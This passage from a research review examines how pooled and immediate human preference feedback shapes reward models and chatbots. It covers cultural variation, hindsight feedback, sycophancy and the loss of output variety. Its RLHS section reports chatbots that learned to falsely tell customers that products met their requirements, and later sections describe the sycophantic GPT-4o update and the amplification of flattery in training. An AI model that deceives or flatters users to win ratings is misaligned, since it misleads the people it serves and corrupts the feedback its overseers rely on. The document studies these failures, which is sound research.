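*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared survey results from different societies with estimates by four language models, across 150 scenarios. After a correction for sampling noise, the estimates varied between societies only about half as much as the survey answers. A reward model built on such a language model might therefore start out underestimating the differences between cultures. However, developers usually put chatbots through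 preference training before release, so the comparison can't show at which stage the differences shrank.

### Candidate answers that are too alike

Labellers can only express a preference that the available answers allow. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to find out how much this matters. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, each with a default chatbot answer and three answers chosen to reflect different values. In most sets, two of these three answers contrasted traditional with secular values, or security (called survival values) with self-expression, and the third balanced the two.

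People's choices varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all of them leaned towards secular and self-expressive values, a combination that matched only 41% of people's preferences.

One example in the paper is a user struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. Suppose a language model gives a faith-based reply one time in 25. The probability that four independent drafts include at least one such reply is 1 − 0.96⁴, or about 15%. In the other 85% or so of cases, a religious labeller must choose among four secular replies, and the choice may reflect only a preference for length or tone. The developer would need about 23 drafts to raise the probability to 60%.

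Negatively correlated sampling makes similar answers less likely to appear together. Zhang and colleagues did this by instructing one model to write all four answers at once and represent diverse values. If the first answer is secular, the next is more likely to draw on faith. Across their prompts, the share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one reflecting survival values rose from 30% to 53%.

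They then tested whether policies could learn a given value from PRISM, which has 27,172 comparisons by 1,500 people. They replaced the human choices with those of an AI judge that always favoured one value, such as tradition, and trained policies with four methods, including DPO. With PRISM's original answers, from 21 language models, the trained policies expressed the value little better than before. With negatively correlated answers from a single model, they beat their original versions about 70% to 90% of the time. The same judge scored the results, so these figures measure whether the policies learned the value, not whether people would like the answers.

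This is good evidence that averaging is not the only problem. Training on the original answers failed even though the judge applied one standard throughout, which left no disagreement to average. Recording who made each choice would not have helped. But more varied answers would also bring out more disagreement between people, so pooling their choices would lose more information.

The researchers released a dataset, Community Alignment, that addresses both problems. It has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries, uses negatively correlated sampling, and keeps each person's choices separate. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. PRISM also keeps people's choices separate, but 99% of it is in English and only one person judged each prompt.

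### Country and language as stand-ins for culture

Researchers usually assign people to a culture by where they live or which language they speak. Of the 90 studies reviewed in *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (2024), 37 used region, 35 used language and 17 used both.

A prompt's language can be a poor guide to the relevant culture. In *CULEMO* (2025), a test of how well language models understand emotions across cultures, naming the country improved accuracy over relying on the prompt's language. The gain was 1% for GPT-4 in Spanish, 5% for Gemini 1.5 in Arabic and 21% for GPT-4 in Hindi. CARB's Arabic questions combine Saudi, Iraqi and Jordanian culture, whereas *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (2026) describes separate preference data for each of the 22 Arab League countries.

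People within a country also disagree. In the survey by Zhang, Milli and colleagues, most people in each country were near the middle of both scales, but a substantial share clearly held each of the four combinations of values. Suppose 60% of people in one country and 40% in another of the same size prefer answer A to B. A reward model can match the preferences of only half of these people if it isn't given their country, and 60% if it is. The other 40% still get the answer they like less, because the model averages over their country instead of over both.

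How much this matters depends on the question. If a guest asks whether to finish everything on the plate, the host's country is part of the situation, because the answer depends on the host's customs whatever the guest's own nationality or opinions. For someone grieving, nationality is weak evidence of whether a faith-based reply would be welcome, and a reward model that inferred religion from it would be stereotyping. Yuan and colleagues warn against using their dataset to make such assumptions about individuals. CARB's knowledge questions are mostly like the dining example, while its value questions are mostly closer to the grief example. This may be one reason values were its hardest domain, since a single right answer for a whole culture makes less sense there.

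## Studies comparing immediate and later judgements

When someone asks whether to leave a steady job for a friend's new business, people who judge the answer immediately can't know how the advice will turn out. Recording who made each judgement doesn't supply that information, and one person can be as short-sighted as a crowd. The information is therefore missing mainly because people judge before the outcome is known. Pooling their judgements loses further information by hiding which users wanted a lasting result.

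### A worked example

Suppose answer A encourages the move and answer B goes through the finances. People choose A in 70% of immediate comparisons, but the same people choose it in only 35% when they compare the answers again a month later. Bradley-Terry training would score A 0.85 above B on the immediate choices and 0.62 below B on the later ones. Carelessness alone can't produce this reversal, because random errors pull a share towards 50% but never past it.

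Suppose also that half the users want encouragement to get through a hard week, and half want a decision they will still stand by later. A's share falls from 80% to 60% in the first group and from 60% to 10% in the second. The table shows which answer each group would get from a reward model trained on each kind of record, and how many users would prefer that answer after a month.

| Comparisons used in training | Users who want encouragement | Users who want a lasting decision | Prefer their answer after a month |
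|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate, pooled | A | A | 35% |
| Immediate, purpose recorded | A | A | 35% |
| After a month, pooled | B | B | 65% |
| After a month, purpose recorded | A | B | 75% |

Recording the purpose gains nothing when judgements are immediate, because both groups choose A. Waiting a month gains 30 points, and also recording the purpose gains another 10. The loss would divide differently with other numbers. The last column is measured against the later judgement, a standard that critics dispute.

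### Simulated shops, restaurants and courses

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a judge who knows the consequences gives better feedback. They reasoned that a customer's immediate rating depends on what the customer expects to happen, so a chatbot can raise the rating by creating false expectations. In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a language model simulates the customer's decision and its outcome before anyone judges the conversation. The outcome doesn't depend on the chatbot's claims, so a false claim about a television may win the sale but can't change the television's simulated resolution.

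The researchers built three settings: an online shop, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. Each conversation concerned three options, each with a price and eight features that could be present, absent or unspecified. The chatbot saw the full list, but the customer had to ask about the options. The customer also had one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution, and in some cases wanted the cheapest option that met it. After the conversation, the customer chose one of the options or none of them.

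True utility was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if they bought something that failed the requirement. If they bought a suitable option, it was the lowest price among the suitable options divided by the price they paid. A customer who paid $1,000 when the cheapest suitable option cost $800 therefore scored 0.8.

Llama-3.1-70B played both the customer and the judge. It compared conversations with two rival shops and picked the one with better service, either straight after the conversations or after learning whether the purchase met the customer's requirement. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 training comparisons for each setting and used them to train small Llama models, separately with DPO and with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that uses a separate reward model. These are the shop results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction rescaled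 to run from −1 to 1.

| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback and PPO, customers were almost perfectly satisfied, but on average they would have done better to buy nothing. Their average true utility was −0.71, which means that at least 71% of them bought something unsuitable. The chatbot had learned to say that products met the requirement when they didn't. In the restaurant and course settings too, immediate feedback raised satisfaction and lowered true utility, while hindsight feedback raised true utility.

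Averaging over people cannot explain this failure, because a single model made all the judgements and its prompt stated the customer's requirement. The customer's wishes didn't change over time either. They wanted an 8K television throughout but had no way to check the claim. With a specification sheet, they could have seen immediately that it was false, whereas the job-seeker could not have learned from any document available that day how the friend's business would do.

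### The human study

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop in ten of the simulated scenarios, half with a chatbot trained on immediate feedback and half with one trained on hindsight. Both chatbots were versions of Llama-3-8B trained with DPO. Participants asked about features or prices, received answers the chatbot had written in advance, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated it again. Buyers could then return the item, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

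| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots would look equally good to a developer who collected only the initial ratings, but ratings for the first later fell by more than a point, while ratings for the second barely changed. The differences in the later ratings, utility and regret were far too large to be chance. However, the whole session took about five minutes, the purchases were imaginary, and the "hindsight" consisted of one fact about a product. The study is therefore strong evidence that people revise a rating when they discover a false claim, but much weaker evidence about how they judge advice after living with the consequences.

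The researchers also checked the simulated judge against people. In ten scenarios with 30 participants each, the judge's choice matched the majority's every time. With only ten scenarios, this result is compatible with a true agreement rate of about 75%. The check also covered only immediate choices between shops, not judgements made after a real delay.

### The limits of simulated consequences

In a simulation, researchers know the truth about every product, so they can show that a training method creates an incentive to mislead and test whether hindsight removes it. The simulated outcomes don't have to be perfect for this. When the small chatbot model simulated the outcomes itself, PPO still raised true utility to 0.12, compared with 0.18 when the 70-billion-parameter model simulated them.

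Simulation can't establish what would happen to a real person who followed the advice. A simulation can look up the result of buying a television in a table, but it would need a language model to predict the result of changing jobs. If that model predicted that most new businesses succeed, it would reward encouragement even when the business would fail. Training would then push the chatbot towards bad advice, even though the chatbot would have no incentive to distort the forecast.

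A judge who sees only the outcome of a choice may also miss a better alternative. Liang and colleagues report a case in which a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The hindsight-trained chatbot described a $950 model as the only one with adjustable racks and left out another at $770. The $950 model did have adjustable racks, so feedback about that purchase alone would not have revealed the $180 overpayment.

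How far ahead the judge must look depends on the decision. Liang and colleagues prove that hindsight feedback approaches the ideal as the horizon grows. If each day's benefit counts γ times as much as the previous day's, stopping after *N* days can leave out up to a fraction γ^(N+1) of the largest possible difference between two outcomes. With γ at 0.99, that is 73% after 30 days, so a month of hindsight could miss most of what matters about a career decision.

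### Asking real users again

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) mainly proposes a method for collecting delayed judgements, but it also reports results from a small trial. Its browser extension, BITE, asks users to rate a chatbot conversation about one of nine topics, such as travel or shopping. When BITE later detects a related email, such as a hotel booking, it shows the conversation again and asks for new ratings. The email doesn't prove that the user followed the advice.

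Eight people used the extension for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. More than two-thirds of all captured conversations were about homework. Trust ratings changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of them (p = 0.045). Relevance ratings changed in 54 cases, but a third of those changes were increases. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy based on a chatbot's answer, then learned that the policy had been repealed. Another raised the relevance and accuracy scores after reading several papers on the subject.

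These results show that the method can capture changes of mind, but not how common they are. The researchers tested five scales, and if the tests were independent, at least one would reach p = 0.045 by chance about a fifth of the time. Users rated single conversations, so a lower score doesn't imply that they would have preferred a different answer. The study also had no control group. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a five-day randomised trial with 992 people, found that repeated exposure by itself changed how competent, useful and close an AI adviser seemed. Ratings can therefore change even if the advice hasn't turned out well or badly.

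### Weeks with a friendly or agreeable assistant

Larger experiments have randomly assigned people to assistants with different conversational styles and followed them for weeks. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025) recruited 2,028 British adults for short conversations every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the internal activations of Llama-3.1-70B to make it more or less relationship-seeking, meaning warm, personal and apparently invested in the user.

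At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. But sadness at the end of conversations, a sign of attachment, grew over the month, and it grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Those versions had no measurable effect on emotional or social health, and the estimates were precise enough to make even small benefits unlikely. People found them no more helpful at any stage.

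Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences typically used in training overestimate people's long-term approval of this behaviour. The experiment supports that conclusion, but preferences did not reverse. The friendlier assistants were still slightly ahead on engagement after a month, so a reward model trained on the later ratings would also favour them, but by less. Participants rated each day's new conversation and did not reassess earlier answers in light of their consequences.

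In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) gave 1,364 Americans a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or no assistant, for three weeks. All three assistants used GPT-4o. The sycophantic one affirmed the user's views, and the topics included questionable choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. In session after session, its users felt better understood, found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards than users of the other two.

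Users of the sycophantic assistant were less satisfied with their real social life than users of the neutral one, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. They spent no less time with other people, and general emotional well-being did not differ. The effect is small, and the researchers had registered the measure as exploratory, but it points to a problem for hindsight feedback. Users' opinion of the assistant stayed high for three weeks, so asking them to rate it later would not have revealed the difference, which the researchers found only by asking about users' social lives.

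Other evidence on companion-like use is harder to interpret. In a four-week trial of 981 people, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, 2025), heavier daily use was associated with more loneliness and dependence. The trial randomised the type of chatbot and conversation but not the amount of use, so lonely people may have talked more. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained companionship to lower well-being through less human contact. Among people who kept using chatbots, however, neither earlier companionship nor intensity of use significantly predicted later well-being after controlling for their initial well-being.

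Ratings from ordinary use show both the value of hindsight and its limits. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated in *Who's in Charge?*. Conversations with the potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions received a thumbs-up more often than average. Approval was well below average when users had already acted on the advice, for instance by sending a partner a message that Claude had drafted, and the outcome was bad. The method partly explains this low approval, because the researchers often identified such cases by users' expressions of regret. Approval stayed above average when users had adopted a false belief, because most of them still held it and so saw nothing to regret.

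Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model favoured disempowering answers, as the users had. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit such answers from Claude, such as making a moral judgement on the user's behalf, and used a standard Anthropic reward model to choose among up to 32 drafts. Selection did not change the rate of disempowering answers much. The reward model had been trained to favour honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may be why it favoured these answers less than the users did.

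### The case for training on lasting benefit

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, argue that providers should offer at least one widely available mode that aims at long-term well-being instead of approval of the next reply. They accept immediate preference as a reasonable target for coding, summarising and looking things up, but are concerned about advice on relationships, habits and hard decisions. In one of their examples, a user keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic interest's mixed signals. Each soothing reply may be harmless, but weeks of them can delay the user from looking honestly at the situation, and ratings of single replies would not capture that delay.

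In the proposed mode, users would choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge who carries out requests, a collaborator who thinks a problem through with them, or a coach who challenges them. Days or weeks later, providers would ask consenting users about regret, clarity and progress towards their goals. They would first use the answers to evaluate models, and then to train them if the measures proved valid. Anderson and colleagues also suggest signals that are easier to collect, such as scoring whether a reply separates sympathy from agreement, or training a model to predict a conversation's outcome from its early turns.

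Later judgements can have biases of their own. A person whose new business failed may remember the advice as worse than it was. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate better judgement from hindsight bias or changed expectations. Their prompts may also have made people more critical by inviting them to reconsider. A later judgement is better informed about the outcome, but it may be less accurate about what anyone could have known at the time.

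Outcomes also depend on much besides the answer. Suppose better advice raises the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 60%, and people judge the advice only by the outcome. Then 40% of those who got the better advice will rate it badly, and half of those who got the worse advice will rate it well. By ordinary statistical standards, a developer would need nearly 400 users for each answer, assigned at random, to detect the difference reliably. Immediate comparisons avoid this problem because one person reads both answers, whereas someone deciding whether to leave a job sees the outcome of only one choice. Anderson and colleagues concede that delayed measures are noisy and raise privacy concerns, but note that companies already optimise for engagement and retention, which can shape users' lives over the long run without anyone checking how.

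Better data would do less to answer the charge of paternalism. An assistant that withholds comfort because it expects the user to be grateful later puts its own forecast above the user's stated wish. Anderson and colleagues respond that users should choose the mode, hear the reason for any challenge and be free to overrule it. They admit that defaults and labels could still steer people. Letting users choose also limits how many people such a mode would reach. In a separate experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people briefly tried all three unlabelled assistants, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Still, nearly half chose one of the others, and choosing after a pleasant conversation differs from deciding beforehand what kind of help one wants.

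### Short-sightedness or a reasonable wish for a quick answer

A person who takes the quick or comforting answer isn't necessarily making a mistake. A nurse mid-shift may want the dose without the pharmacology, and may want the same tomorrow. Sharma and colleagues similarly argue that someone who relies on satellite navigation and forgets how to steer by the stars has lost no skill they need to live by their values. Neither a thumbs-up nor a later drop in ratings is enough to distinguish a user who got what they wanted from one who was pleased and then harmed.

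To tell hindsight from a change of purpose, researchers would have to ask users, before the answer arrives, whether they want something quick, some comfort, or a result that will last. They would then show each user two answers, record the immediate choice, and randomly decide which answer the user can act on. Once the consequences were known, the user would choose again between the same two answers. It would also help to ask whether the answer did what the user wanted at the time, and which kind of answer the user would want for the next similar question.

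Studies should also ask some users to choose again before any consequences appear, to measure how often people change their choices anyway. In the small test with people's own ChatGPT queries, about a third of choices changed within three days. Changes made after the consequences appear would be evidence that the outcome mattered only if they exceeded that rate and went mostly in one direction.

If people who asked for a quick answer still choose it after learning what they gave up for it, their immediate feedback was sound, and training against it would serve them worse. If people who asked for a lasting result first choose the pleasing answer and later reject it, their immediate feedback was short-sighted by their own standard. A third group would ask for comfort, receive it, and wish a month later that the assistant had argued with them. The data could show how large this group is, but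 not whether the assistant should have followed their earlier wish or their later one.

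## Effects on the behaviour of trained and deployed models

Users see a policy's answers, not the reward model's scores. A weakness in the scores may not carry over to the policy, which may already be able to write for a nurse and keep that ability through training. The weakness may also grow, because training amplifies small differences in score. The most direct way to find out is to train several policies that differ only in their reward model and compare their behaviour.

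### Policies trained with different reward models

To validate CARB, their cultural benchmark, Zhang and colleagues took a version of Llama 3.1 that had learned from example answers but not yet from preferences, and trained it separately with each of 17 reward models. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt. They then evaluated the resulting models on three existing tests of cultural knowledge and behaviour. One test has fixed answers, and GPT-4o rated the open-ended answers in the other two.

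Reward models with higher CARB scores produced policies that did better on these tests. A straight-line fit to CARB scores accounted for more than 60% of the variation in results (r² > 0.6), compared with less than 10% for M-RewardBench, a general benchmark translated from English. The researchers also used 20 reward models to choose among 16 drafts, and CARB again predicted the results much better than M-RewardBench did.

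Differences in cultural judgement between reward models therefore seem to affect the policies trained with them, and a translated general benchmark can miss these differences. With only 17 reward models, however, an r² of 0.6 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.8. The reward models also differed in their base models and training data, so one with broader world knowledge could score well on CARB and train a better policy regardless of how its comparisons were collected. The experiment didn't vary whether comparisons were pooled, so it can't show that pooling made any policy worse.

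Ma and colleagues ran a smaller version of this experiment for Personalized RewardBench. Six scalar reward models guided a policy with half a billion parameters, first by choosing among 16 drafts and then through PPO training. The reward models did not see the user's profile. A larger language model scored the final answers by how well they covered the points each user wanted. The table shows average scores across the three subjects, on a scale from 0 to 1.

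| Reward model | Rank on the benchmark | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 1 | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 2 | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork-V2-1B | 3 | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork-V2-3B | 4 | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2-20B | 5 | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 6 | 0.219 | 0.329 |
| None (original policy) | – | 0.136 | 0.136 |

The benchmark's ranking of six reward models had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with their ranking under best-of-N and 0.37 with their ranking under PPO. A random ordering would do at least that well about a third of the time for best-of-N and a quarter of the time for PPO. This is weak evidence for Ma and colleagues' claim that the benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will steer a policy. Measures that give most weight to the top of the list look much better, because the benchmark picked the best reward model. But the model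 it ranked last, with accuracy close to chance, came second under both methods. Ma and colleagues point out that each accuracy is based on hundreds of answer pairs, which makes the individual accuracies reliable, but the correlations are still based on only six models.

PPO training also lowered the policy's score in seven of the 18 combinations of reward model and subject, and with InternLM2-20B the score fell below 0.01 on two subjects. Ma and colleagues had set the penalty for drifting from the original model to zero, so the policy could produce text that the reward model scored highly but no user would want. The ranking may therefore depend more on how easily the policy could exploit each reward model than on how well each reward model judged personal needs.

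Best-of-N selection avoids much of this problem because the drafts come from the unchanged policy. All six reward models chose drafts that scored better than the original policy's answers, even though none of them had any information about the user. Individual users evidently share some preferences with most people, and a reward model can learn those from pooled comparisons.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

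OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

According to this account, OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, follow the company's written guidelines (the Model Spec), and please users. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says it focused too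 much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

The size of the ratings' contribution is uncertain. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and OpenAI published no comparison showing the effect of removing any one of them. OpenAI also reported that memory of a user made sycophancy worse in some cases, so giving a model more context does not always help.

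The ratings also differed from the comparisons that train a standard reward model, because each came from the user who had asked the question and concerned a single answer. So the main loss was probably of the kind in the job example, where people judge advice before they know how it turns out. OpenAI acknowledged that one default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users, but did not blame the sycophancy on averaging their preferences.

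OpenAI's checks before release relied on similar feedback. A small number of users tried the new version, and their ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage all seemed favourable. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the model anyway, which it later called the wrong decision.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how a slight bias among raters can become a strong one in the policy. They prove that if agreement with users' false beliefs is overrepresented among the original model's high-scoring answers, training makes the policy agree with those beliefs more often. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a reward model scores every agreeing answer above every correcting one. If 10% of the original model's drafts agree with the user, the highest-scoring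 of 16 drafts will agree 81% of the time. If only one draft in a thousand agrees, the figure is 1.6%, so the effect is much smaller when the original model gives the correct answer high probability.

Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of a set of factual questions that included a user's mistaken belief. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Using the reward models to choose among more drafts made agreement more frequent on those prompts and correction more frequent on the others. The researchers conjecture that the bias towards agreement is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, as ChatGPT users do when they rate its answers, but this remains untested. Reward models also differ, and the Anthropic one that Sharma and colleagues tested did little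 to favour disempowering answers.

### Length, formatting and variety

A reward model that can't tell users apart may rely on features that people usually like. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as length or technical jargon. They tested four reward models trained on the same public comparison dataset and three commercial language models used as judges. The models preferred the version with a list or similar structure in 89.5% of pairs and the longer version in 60.1%.

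People also liked structured answers, so the reward models' scores went against the human majority in only about 15% of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they went against it more than half the time. A reward model that generally scores jargon higher would favour the clinical answer to the painkiller question even when a patient is asking. Labellers had only slightly favoured jargon in the training data, choosing it in 54.4% of pairs where just one answer used it. This fits the idea that reward models turn a weak tendency in pooled comparisons into a strong rule. But the evidence is correlational, and the study measured scores, not the answers of a policy trained on them.

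Preference training may also make a policy's answers more alike. In an example from *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025), people like two synonyms about equally, but the optimal RLHF policy would still use one of them nearly all the time. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras measured the variety of answers after each training stage of Olmo 3, a family of open models, in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). They generated 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the original model's variety.

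| Stage | Think version | Instruct version |
|---|---|---|
| Training on example answers | −62 | −38 |
| Preference training (DPO) | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | +4 | −5 |
| Variety remaining | 38 | 34 |

The Think version learned from the reasoning of two other models, while the Instruct version had a broader set of examples. In both, most of the loss of variety came before preference training. The preference pairs were also largely synthetic, so even the 23-point drop is weak evidence about pooled human choices. Versions that went straight to reinforcement learning on checkable tasks kept 93% of the original variety on average.

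A model's answers may also narrow for other reasons. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising the average reward is enough to narrow them, even when several answers are valid. If so, narrowing would occur even if every user wanted the same thing. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that annotators favour conventional answers over equally correct but less typical ones. A perfectly accurate reward model would preserve this bias. The same paper found that some fine-tuned models vary more than their target data, so narrowing isn't inevitable.

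### Medicine, law, fiction and code

In medicine, deployed models adapt to the person asking. For *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) wrote 19 mental-health cases in three versions, as a clinician, a caregiver and a patient might describe them. They asked 41 models five questions about each version and collected 35,055 answers. Many models gave clinicians a consultation-style answer and gave caregivers and patients simpler, more hedged advice.

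However, the models may have been responding to how the messages were written. The clinician's version named the diagnosis in clipped medical shorthand, and the patient's version had misspellings and run-on sentences. The study doesn't show what happens when a nurse types the same words as a patient, as in the painkiller example. It also doesn't show whether the simpler advice served patients well, because experts often disagree about such cases and the researchers deliberately set no correct answers.

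Two other studies suggest that combining clinicians' and patients' ratings would lose information. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers to patients' questions. Laypeople had more trouble understanding the ChatGPT answers that physicians considered more complete and accurate. With Gemini, however, laypeople put more trust in the answers that physicians found more accurate. *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026) reports that patients gave reworded answers near-maximum ratings for trust and tone, while experts rated no model above physicians for accuracy or precision.

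The review *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* cites a study in which AI answers averaged 211 words and physicians' answers averaged 52. Patients often appreciated the detail, but it can overwhelm some of them. None of this work traces the behaviour to a reward model, and physicians may write shorter answers because they are busy.

Developers can also supply the missing context by offering a separate product to a specific group of users. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that OpenAI offers a separate version of ChatGPT to verified physicians, physician assistants, pharmacists and nurses with advanced qualifications in the United States. Many ward nurses would still have to use the general version.

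In law, the context a reward model may overlook is often a set of retrieved documents. An assistant should rely on these documents and decline to answer if they don't contain the answer. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, tested whether models reward this behaviour. On a general benchmark, 14 open language models and several specialised reward models did only slightly better than chance. The scoring method used for the language models favours short answers, which may explain part of the weakness.

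The researchers blame training data that rewards fluency and helpfulness over faithfulness to the documents. As evidence, they report that training on pairs in which the documents determined the better answer raised accuracy on questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia, by up to 25.6 points. The documents were in the input, so this is a case of ignored context. The improvement shows that different comparisons can raise the scores, but not that pooling caused the problem. The labels also came from language models. The effect on a legal assistant's own answers is an inference.

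Readers of fiction may want something unusual, and a reward for the generally preferred story can't reflect that. Karouzos and colleagues found that 16 stories from the original Olmo model were about as varied as seven completely different stories, compared with fewer than three after training. An AI judge still preferred the trained models' stories more than 97% of the time. A single reader may be better off with a trained model, even though it gives readers with different tastes much the same story. As with the other tasks, pooled human comparisons are only a possible cause of the lost variety.

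Loss of variety is less worrying in code. On a set of short Python problems, Karouzos and colleagues attribute 38% of the loss to narrowing among correct programs and the rest to the elimination of wrong ones. Olmo's final training stage rewarded programs that passed tests, so that reward didn't depend on human preferences. But tests don't distinguish between two passing programs when only one is simple enough for a beginner to maintain.

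### The place of pooled comparisons in current training

Published training recipes now use pooled human comparisons alongside other signals. Olmo 3's training combines example answers, 200,000 to 260,000 preference pairs, and about 105,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. OpenAI's 2025 account includes written guidelines and correctness among its signals but doesn't state how much each signal counts, so the influence of user preferences on ChatGPT is unknown.

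Human comparisons still matter most for tasks whose answers cannot be checked automatically. Nvidia, for example, trained Nemotron 3 Super with RLHF for general conversation, alongside reinforcement learning on other tasks. General conversation includes advice and explanation, where a user's purpose or expertise is most likely to reverse which of two answers they prefer.

Developers and governments still collect human comparisons of chatbot answers. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government site where people compare answers in French. The paper warns that some visitors may vote without reading both answers carefully, or judge by length, tone or formatting.

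Replacing people with AI judges doesn't necessarily remove these biases. In tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, the three commercial judges preferred the more flattering answer in about 75% to 85% of pairs, while people preferred it in about 50%.

### Context that the policy reads for itself

A capable model can adjust its answer when a user says "I'm a nurse", but training with a reward model that ignores this statement can weaken the adjustment. The formula for the ideal policy shows by how much. Suppose the original model gives the clinical answer to 90% of users who say they are nurses, and the reward model scores the plain answer suited to patients 0.1 higher for everybody. With a penalty coefficient of 0.05, training multiplies the odds of the plain answer by about 7.4, and the nurses' share of clinical answers falls to 55%. If the gap is 0.2, the share falls to 14%, so most nurses get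 the plain answer even though the policy still treats nurses and patients differently.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) found in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that training can also damage a model's ability to use context. They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, one for each side of a cultural value such as individualism or collectivism. They trained models towards one side, then told them to answer from the other. At first, the models followed these instructions easily. As training continued, they increasingly gave the trained answer whatever the instruction said, even on topics that had not appeared in training. The models lost more of this ability when the penalty for drifting from the original model was weaker.

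The models also became worse at recognising which answer matched the requested view, so most failures were not simple refusals to follow the instruction. The damage was largely reversible. Dierking and colleagues briefly trained versions of Llama 3.1 on recognition questions alone, after their scores on following and recognising the other view had fallen close to zero. Both scores rose above 90%, and the models mostly kept their trained default. The recognition questions and the instructions had similar wording, which may explain some of the recovery.

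These experiments are close to a worst case because the models were trained on multiple-choice questions about one value at a time, usually with every label on the same side. When the models wrote free-form answers, they kept the ability to argue for the other view for longer. Commercial training combines many goals, including following instructions, and the medical results suggest that deployed models retain much of their ability to adapt. But the tests by Lu and colleagues showed that this ability is imperfect. Nobody has trained the same frontier model with a more context-sensitive reward model for comparison, so such tests can't show how much of the shortfall comes from the reward model.

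Reading the conversation also doesn't help the policy when the prompt leaves out the relevant fact, as many of the queries that Malaviya and colleagues screened did. The policy then has to ask a question, guess from the wording, or give its default answer, and a pooled reward affects the default answer most directly.

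## Methods for detecting lost context

A developer can look for hidden context by examining patterns of disagreement among the human comparisons. To look for ignored context, the developer can change the information about the user in the prompt and check whether the reward model's scores change.

### Hidden context: scores with a variance

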